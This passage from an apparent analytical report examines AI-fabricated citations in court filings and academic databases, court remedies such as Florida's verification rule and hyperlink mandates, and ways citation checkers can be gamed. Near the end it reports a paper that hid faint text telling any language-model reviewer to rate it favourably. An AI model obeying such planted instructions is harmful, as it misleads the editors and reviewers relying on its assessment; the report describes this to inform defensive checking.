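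In 26 of the 50, invented cases were the only error. Social Science Space reports the same order for incidents up to mid-December 2025, with fabricated citations the most common, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. If these figures described all faulty citations in court filings, checking that each cited source exists would be by far the most useful remedy.

Court decisions describe only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions. An invented case is easy to notice because a search finds nothing, but noticing a false quotation requires reading the real opinion, and noticing a misstated holding requires understanding it too. The database therefore probably overstates the proportion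 of errors that are invented cases. It also leaves out errors that a lawyer corrected before filing, which are the ones a good checker would have prevented.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the collection's entries in October and found that, of 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many entries record only a warning, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases.

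The database does not show whether tools with vetted collections are safer. In most of the American cases involving lawyers, the court did not identify the tool. Of the 117 cases that name one, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. That is a larger share for legal products than one might expect if vetted collections prevented all errors. But the counts do not separate citations of invented cases from misuse of real ones, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each tool without incident.

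The trend is uncertain too. In February 2026, Elrod cited Charlotin's data and wrote that the problem was getting worse. By November, however, the quarterly counts showed a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explained the decline, and that he did not consider hallucinations a major problem.

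Some of that decline may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 1,622 entries between late December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly counts for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. If those counts are based on decision dates, Charlotin added about 230 older decisions during the year. He will presumably add more from the third quarter. One proposal listed in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) would require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. That would reduce the delay but still miss errors that nobody noticed.

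### Four remedies and the errors they reach

American courts have adopted or considered several rules to keep fabricated citations out of filings. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone other than the filer can see that someone checked the citations.

| Remedy | What the filer must do | Would it expose an invented case? | Would it expose a false quotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | State that no AI was used or that a person checked its output | Only if the filer really checks | Only if the filer really checks |
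| Florida's 2026 rule | Vouch that every authority exists and is accurately cited | Only if the filer really checks | Only if the filer checks the text as well |
| Hyperlink rule | Link every authority to an official site or reputable database | Yes, if someone opens the links | No, but a reader can check it faster |
| Screening at filing | Attach a copy of every case for software to match | Yes, unless the copy is also false | Only if the software searches the text |

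Individual judges, such as Brantley Starr in Texas, began issuing certification orders in 2023, and at least 300 judges now have similar orders, according to the National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Oliver Roberts, the lawyer who wrote it, argues that the orders add nothing to Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing already vouches that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law.

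The Fifth Circuit reached a similar conclusion after considering a certification rule. It received 13 public comments, many from people who called the rule unnecessary, and decided to issue a reminder instead. In *Fletcher*, it then fined Hersh under its existing powers. Courts can evidently punish false citations without a new rule, so the case for a new rule depends on whether it prevents more of them.

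Roberts takes the rising number of cases as proof that certification does not work. This is weak evidence, because AI use was growing at the same time and he does not compare courts that require certification with courts that don't. He argues more convincingly that a lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases it cites will probably sign a certification without reading them too.

### Florida's verification rule

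In June 2026, Florida replaced varying local certification orders with a single statewide rule. The Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to certify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." Lower courts in the state may no longer require filers to disclose AI use or submit separate certificates of accuracy.

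The rule is a form of open verification because it lets people cite anything and makes them responsible for checking it. It applies to every false citation regardless of how it arose, so a court does not have to prove that someone used AI. Proving that took the Fifth Circuit two rounds of questions in *Fletcher*.

The new duty is stricter than the one beside it, which requires a signer to vouch only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" that there are good grounds for the document. The new clause has no such qualification, so read literally, even an honest mistake breaches it. Courts may choose not to punish such mistakes, and before punishing anyone they must give the signer notice and a chance to respond. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

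The rule doesn't define "accurately cited", so it's unclear whether the phrase covers errors like those in *Farris*. It could cover only the name, volume and page, which were correct there, or it could also cover the quotation and the holding. The rule also doesn't assign anyone to check filings as they arrive, so a false citation will still come to light only when an opponent or a judge looks for the case.

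The federal court for the Middle District of Florida has ordered litigants to certify that they either used no generative AI or carefully reviewed its output, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*. One of its judges has asked for a uniform federal rule, which a committee was due to consider in October 2026.

### A link for every authority

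Roberts proposes a model rule requiring every citation in an electronic filing to carry a working link to the source, either on an official government site or in a widely used, reputable research database that the court can reasonably access. The rule is therefore a closed allowlist, although a large one, with exceptions. Its main advantage over certification is that a missing link is visible. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case will usually discover the problem before filing.

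New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require links to legal authorities since 2020, and Alberta already had its rule on links when the lawyer in *Reddy* ignored it. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases* (2026) repeats a claim by Alexander Dumont of Project Counsel Media that Illinois will be the first court system to formalise the proposal for mandatory hyperlinks. But Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* reports that no court has formally implemented it.

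Tyler Maulsby, who represented one of the lawyers in *Mata*, told Law360 that an AI system can invent a web address as easily as a case. The model rule partly addresses this by requiring links to work at the time of filing, but someone still has to open them. He also noted that leading legal AI tools already supply links, and that lawyers using them have still cited fake cases because they did not follow the links.

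The rule would have done little about the two appeals from 2026. Hersh attributed quotations to nine decisions, and all nine could have had working links. A judge could have opened each link and searched for the quotation in seconds, saving the court time, but the errors would still have reached the court. Roberts concedes that lawyers could still misrepresent valid authorities.

The most serious objection is cost. Daniel Ho of Stanford told Law360 that many links would lead to expensive research databases that not every lawyer can use. People without lawyers are usually worse off. In a New York case mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), a man who represented himself said he lacked access to specialised legal resources.

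A free link would be enough for most citations, since CourtListener, Google Scholar, Justia and FindLaw all publish opinions without charge. Decisions that have only a Westlaw or Lexis number are harder to link. They were a large part of the 4% or more of correct citations that CourtListener could not match in Liu and colleagues' test on federal appeals briefs. The share may be higher in fields that rely on unpublished trial court decisions.

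Someone without a subscription who found such a case in a library or in another brief could not link to it. The model rule exempts authorities that are not reasonably available in electronic form, but a decision on Westlaw is available to anyone who pays. The person would have to claim "undue burden" instead, and the judge could reject that claim.

A link to a paid database also makes the reader pay for access. The model rule requires only that the court be able to open the link. An opponent without a subscription could not, even though the opponent exposed the invented cases in *Reddy*. Alberta's rule handles this better by requiring a copy when no link is available. A court could go further and require a copy whenever the link leads to a paid site, at least where copyright allows.

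Roberts deals with the burden mainly through exemptions. People who represent themselves would not have to add links unless a judge ordered it, and lawyers with limited office technology could be excused. These exemptions are humane, but they would excuse many of the filers who make the errors. Self-represented people account for 59% of the American cases in Vaquill's count. Riana Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 cases of lawyers' AI errors for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and found that the firms involved were overwhelmingly solo practices or small firms. If courts used the exemptions freely, the rule would apply mostly to large firms, which already have the means to check.

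Requiring links from everyone, while accepting free sites and allowing copies, would address more of the problem at a lower cost to poor litigants. People who cannot afford a lawyer would still have extra work, but they are also harmed when a brief relies on cases that do not exist. Self-represented parties in Florida and Alberta already have to make sure that their authorities are real.

### Screening before a judge reads the brief

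All of these rules leave the first check to the filer. In *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (National Law Review, 2026), Ryan Walter proposes adding an automatic check. Lawyers would attach a copy of every case they cite, and the court's electronic filing system would reject any filing that had a citation without a matching copy. Walter suggests that this would add little work because lawyers could save each case as they read it.

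Walter argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text to attach, but the lawyers in *Mata* supplied the text of false opinions written by ChatGPT. A filing system that checked only for a document with the right name would have accepted them. The court would also have to compare the copies with an independent record, so the gaps in free databases would again be a problem.

Those gaps matter more when software can reject a filing. Suppose a court matched citations against CourtListener alone and the database lacked 4% of real cases. If the gaps fell at random, a brief with 30 sound citations would have a 71% chance of containing at least one that the software could not find (1 − 0.96^30). In practice, the missing cases would cluster in certain briefs, so fewer would be affected, but many honest filers would still have to explain themselves, perhaps on the day of a deadline.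 The software could avoid this harm by accepting the filing and sending the filer and the court a list of unmatched citations.

Software could also search the attached copies for each quotation, though Walter does not propose this. It would have found no match for the 15 quotations that Hersh attributed to court decisions or for the two that Howe took from cases. Catching misstated holdings would still require a reader or a capable model. The copies would have to include the whole opinion, and the software would have to allow for the ellipses and bracketed changes that lawyers often use in legitimate quotations.

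Some courts may start screening citations without a new rule. BriefCatch, which makes writing software for lawyers, is offering its citation checker to federal and state courts, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). Its founder expects lawyers to check their citations more carefully once they know that the court will too. This seems plausible, since *Reddy* shows that a rule achieves little when nobody expects a check. But court staff would have to review the flagged citations, and Slomanson warns in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (2026) that verification rules could strain the limited resources of California's courts.

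Courts also have to decide what a filer may do after a warning. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case described by Vaquill AI, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The edited filing would pass any check that its sources exist, because the fabricated ones were gone. The judge ruled that the deletions did not correct the filing and called them a coverup. The penalties and legal fees came to $110,204, the largest amount in Charlotin's database for an American case involving a lawyer.

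## Evidence that lists and checkers can be gamed

Google Scholar once listed 380 citations for a researcher who did not exist, some of them to papers that nobody had written. Vetted collections exclude most such material, but peer-reviewed journals have also published work based on invented sources. Neither an allowlist nor open verification by itself stops a writer from citing a real work for something it doesn't say. Most documented cases are experiments, careless mistakes or attempts to raise citation counts. There is little evidence of people deliberately trying to get a fabricated source past a checker.

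### Invented papers in Google Scholar

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, made up an author at a made-up university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name. Once the articles were on preprint servers, Google Scholar ranked the author as the 36th most cited scientist in "Fake News". All 380 citations came from the author's own articles. Some of the articles also cited papers by the same author that did not exist, and Google Scholar created entries for those papers and counted the citations to them.

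A checker that accepts a Google Scholar entry as proof of existence would have passed these references. The entries can also outlast the documents. One server deleted its copies of the articles after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations. Someone who looks up such a reference by hand finds a record but no document, as they might for a genuine but obscure old report.

In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) describe posting six documents by a fake researcher on a university website. The references in those documents sharply raised citation counts in Google Scholar's profiles.

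Google Scholar also lists many machine-written papers that do exist. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) examined a selection of papers that already looked suspicious. They attributed two-thirds of them at least partly to undisclosed chatbot use, as Mind Matters reports in *Yes, AI can generate science too! Too often, it’s junk science*. That share doesn't apply to Google Scholar as a whole. Machine-written papers that exist rightly pass an existence check, however bad they are.

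The data scientist Elle O'Brien got a Google Scholar alert that a new publication had cited her work. According to Retraction Watch, the publication seemed to be a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues, listed under the names of six people who do not exist. It is unclear who benefits from such copies. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) describes AI-generated papers on the networking site ResearchGate that cite one researcher far more than others, apparently raising his citation counts.

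### Extra references in Crossref records

Crossref stores the reference lists that publishers send it, and other databases copy them. Some lists include references that do not appear in the papers. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) call these "sneaked references" in *Detection of metadata manipulations*. They found at least 80,205 of them in the records of 2,782 papers from one journal, an average of 29 per paper. All of them cited that journal, and one article gained 6,059 citations this way. The databases OpenAlex and Dimensions showed about 1,800 and 1,700 citations for that article, so some of the false citations had spread to both.

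The researchers detected the extra references in two ways. One method finds the last reference printed in the paper, locates it in the Crossref list and counts every reference after it. The other searches the paper's text for each reference in the Crossref list, scores the closest passage from 0 to 100 and treats the reference as absent if the score is below 60. The methods gave different results for 7.3% of the papers, but their totals differed by less than 1%.

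A simpler program, which compared only the lengths of the lists, was much less successful at screening the wider literature. It flagged 4.2 million of 47 million articles (about 9%), but many were probably false alarms, because PDF-reading software often misses references and some papers print references in a separate supplement. Screening a database for false records therefore has the same difficulty as screening papers for fabricated sources.

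Sneaked references cite real articles, so they would not mislead a checker that uses Crossref only to confirm that a title and DOI belong together. They matter more for a checker that treats citations as evidence that a work exists. They also show that a publisher can register details that don't match its own papers.

### When the same invention appears twice

The audit in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabricated title could pass if authors copy it from each other or a model invents it more than once.

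Researchers sometimes copy faulty references, as when 16 papers repeated the same wrong title for AugMix. AugMix is a real paper, but an invented one could spread the same way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, while 42% admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

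There is less evidence on whether chatbots repeatedly invent the same source, and it is mixed. The same article mentions an early study in which ChatGPT, asked again, returned the same fabricated titles with different years and PubMed numbers. But the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced fabrications that had already appeared in print. One chatbot may repeat its own fabrications more often than different chatbots invent the same paper. If many authors use the same chatbot, a checker could still count that chatbot's repeated error as several independent citations.

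Repeated citations of a fabricated paper may give different years and identifiers, which is unusual for a real paper. A checker that compared these details across citations, as well as the title, would catch some repeated fabrications, but not those that authors had copied exactly.

### Unreliable works in vetted collections

Scopus admits journals only after an independent board has reviewed them. Ibrahim and colleagues compared Scopus with Google Scholar for five real researchers whose Google Scholar profiles looked suspicious, using citations from each researcher's best year. Scopus recorded an average of 96% fewer citations than Google Scholar for these researchers, compared with 43% fewer for similar researchers with ordinary profiles.

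If one citation in 100 were suspicious, counting only citations in Scopus would reduce the suspicious share to about one in 1,400 but also discard 43 of every 100 ordinary citations. These rates come from only five suspicious researchers, whom Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their extreme profiles, so they may not apply more widely.

Approval by a reputable publisher does not guarantee that references are real either. In April 2025, Springer Nature published a machine learning textbook with 46 references. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of them did not exist or contained serious errors. The publisher retracted the book in July. The editors of a higher education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that Taylor & Francis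 retracted the editorial after the editors could not explain the errors.

An allowlist of publishers or journals would have approved both works until someone removed them, and removal can take a long time. Topaz's team found papers with fabricated references in PubMed Central, and publishers had not yet acted on most of them. A few of these papers may have come from a paper mill.

A list that identified journals only by title would also accept articles from hijacked journals, which are websites that publish under a real journal's name without its editors' involvement. A list that did not record retractions would still accept withdrawn papers. Tay warns that a retraction can also come too late for researchers who have already repeated a paper's claims, especially in reviews that combine many studies.

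### A disease that did not exist

In early 2024, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly linked to screen time. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the text stated outright that the paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

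Within two years, four major chatbots were describing the symptoms of bixonimania, according to the newsletter aicentral. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described the symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling these out.

Three researchers at an Indian medical institute also cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted their article after the hoax came to light. Osmanovic Thunström believes that their article made the condition more credible to chatbots, but she does not compare the chatbots' answers before and after it appeared.

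An existence check would have correctly passed the preprints while they were online, because they were real documents. An allowlist of peer-reviewed journals would have excluded them, but if it included *Cureus*, it would have admitted the article that relied on them. Even a support check could have approved that article as a source for the claim that bixonimania is an emerging condition, because the article contained that claim.

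### Real decisions cited for law they do not contain

In January 2026, the defendants in a Delaware lawsuit told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal rules. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that Rollo had deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions.

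For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the rule that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) nearly always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* does not contain that rule and is about using company money for personal benefit. Rollo nevertheless wrote to the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

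The correction would have made the errors harder for software to find. A program that searches each opinion for the words in quotation marks would probably have flagged the false quotations in the first version. It would have had nothing to search for in the second, even though the brief still made the same false claims about the law.

A rule that someone must check citations is of little use if the person who signs the document doesn't find out whether it was followed. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo, who had chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, left the checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared his firm, which had a policy requiring lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

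The same court had found similar errors in another case a year earlier (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). A motion about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, relied on a decision that did not involve discovery. The motion also attributed a sentence to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* that the judge could not find in any case from Delaware or elsewhere.

Models make similar substitutions without intent to deceive. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a nonexistent judge with a real case by a different judge.

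A fabricated reference can pass a checker that tests each part separately. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes references that pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published, or combine the surnames of researchers in the right field who never wrote a paper together. To catch these, a checker has to test whether all the details belong to the same work.

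### How much of this is deliberate?

The clearest evidence of deliberate gaming concerns citation counts. Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations for their fictional author, and these appeared in five papers. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, although they discussed the politics of fake news. The purchase was meant to raise a citation count, not to get an invented source accepted.

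The Crossref cases are less clearly manipulation. Besançon and colleagues could not tell whether the 80,205 references came from manipulation or from a fault in the journal's registration process. They found a dental journal that had padded every reference list to 155 entries with the same leftover references, which they consider an honest error. An earlier article, *Sneaked references* (2023), attributes some but not all cases to careless record-keeping. In one publisher's records, the extra references mainly benefited two scholars, who gained 3,103 and 1,564 citations, and a few of the publisher's own journals. The publisher removed the extra references when Crossref asked.

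Most fabricated references in published papers fit careless use of a chatbot better than a citation scheme. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* finds that senior authors on arXiv papers with such references had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers. When the invented references name identifiable researchers, those researchers have 69% more publications than the people named in comparable real references. We would expect a citation scheme to benefit a paper's own authors or someone who paid them, but these references mostly benefit well-known scholars who probably had nothing to do with the paper.

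At least one author has tried to manipulate an AI reader directly. Retraction Watch describes a paper that contained an instruction, in text too small and faint to notice, for any language model reviewing it to give a favourable assessment. The publisher retracted the paper. The instruction was aimed at peer review, but a support checker that uses a language model also reads documents that other people wrote, and some of those could contain similar instructions.

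The lack of known attacks on reference checkers is weak evidence that they are safe. Few journals or courts checked references automatically until recently, so people had little reason to evade the checks. An audit would also be likely to miss a successful evasion. As more conferences reject papers over a single bad reference, the incentive to evade the checks will grow.

### Where each design places its trust

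An allowlist depends on the people who decide what to admit. They can investigate a journal before approving it and remove it later, but any mistake affects everyone who uses the list. Open verification relies on several databases, some of which admit almost anything. In the University of Borås' *AI-fabricated "junk science" floods Google Scholar*, Jutta Haider points out that Google Scholar has no quality assurance procedures.

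Checking references against several databases helps guard against false records only if the databases have to agree. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* counts a reference as confirmed if it scores highly enough in at least one database. Under that rule, a false record only has to get into the database with the weakest admission standards, and each database added to reduce false alarms gives false records another way in.

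The table shows how the documented cases would probably have fared if the allowlist contained peer-reviewed journals, including *Cureus*, and published court decisions.

| Source | Lookup that accepts any record | Allowlist | Person who reads the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar entry with no paper behind it | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, because there is nothing to read |
| Bixonimania preprint | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, if they notice that the paper calls itself made up |
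| *Cureus* article citing the preprint, before its retraction | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, unless they also check its references |
| *Perconti*, cited for a rule it does not contain | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The allowlist does better than the lookup in the first two cases, and neither helps in the last two. All four sources are bad for the purpose, so the table doesn't show the allowlist's main drawback, which is that it also rejects sound works.

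### Requiring two databases to agree

One improvement is to accept a reference only if at least two databases have it. Suppose a checker uses four databases whose errors are independent, and each holds 90% of real works and has a false record for 1% of fabricated references.

| Rule | Fabricated references accepted | Real references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Found in at least one database | 3.9% | 0.01% |
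| Found in at least two databases | 0.06% | 0.37% |

Requiring a second match would stop about 98% of the fabrications that the first rule lets through. It would also reject 37 times as many real references, though still fewer than one in 250.

The databases are not independent, because OpenAlex and Dimensions both use Crossref's data, which is how the sneaked citations reached them. If all three agree, their records may all come from one publisher.

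The journal itself is a better second source. Retraction Watch reports that when a colleague could not find two recent articles, the hospital librarian Jessica Waite opened the journal issues where they should have appeared. She found different articles there and concluded that the references were false. This check doesn't rely on an index, and it works well for journals with page numbers or tables of contents, but not for unpublished manuscripts.

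### Recording when a work was admitted

A checker can also look at when a record first appeared. If Google Scholar creates an entry for a title because a new manuscript cites it, that entry should not count as evidence that the source exists. A journal could ignore any record created after it received the manuscript. This would prevent a citation from being used as evidence for itself, but it would not catch a fabricated source that earlier papers had already cited.

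Dates can also reveal unusual citation patterns. In half of the sneaked references that Besançon and colleagues found, the cited article had been registered less than 73 days earlier, and the most common gap was six days. But researchers also cite new work for good reasons, especially in fast-moving fields, so a short gap should lead to a closer look rather than a rejection.

An allowlist also needs the date each work was removed. The Springer Nature textbook was an approved publication in June 2025 and was retracted in August. With both dates, a publisher could find every paper that cited the book in between and notify those papers' authors, as well as prevent new citations.

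### Opening the source

Of these defences, only a support check, which compares a claim with the text of the cited source, would have caught the misuse of *Perconti*. It also catches Google Scholar entries that have no document behind them, because there is no text to compare. To be effective, it has to examine every claim attached to a citation, including those without quotation marks.

Checking a claim against its source's text is weaker against false documents that have a full text. The 20 articles by the fictional author could have supported whatever ChatGPT wrote in them, just as the false opinions in *Mata* contained the law that the lawyers needed. A checker therefore has to get the text from somewhere other than the person citing it, and for claims that matter, it may also have to check the source's own references. In the *Cureus* case, following the references would have led to a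 preprint that said it was made up.
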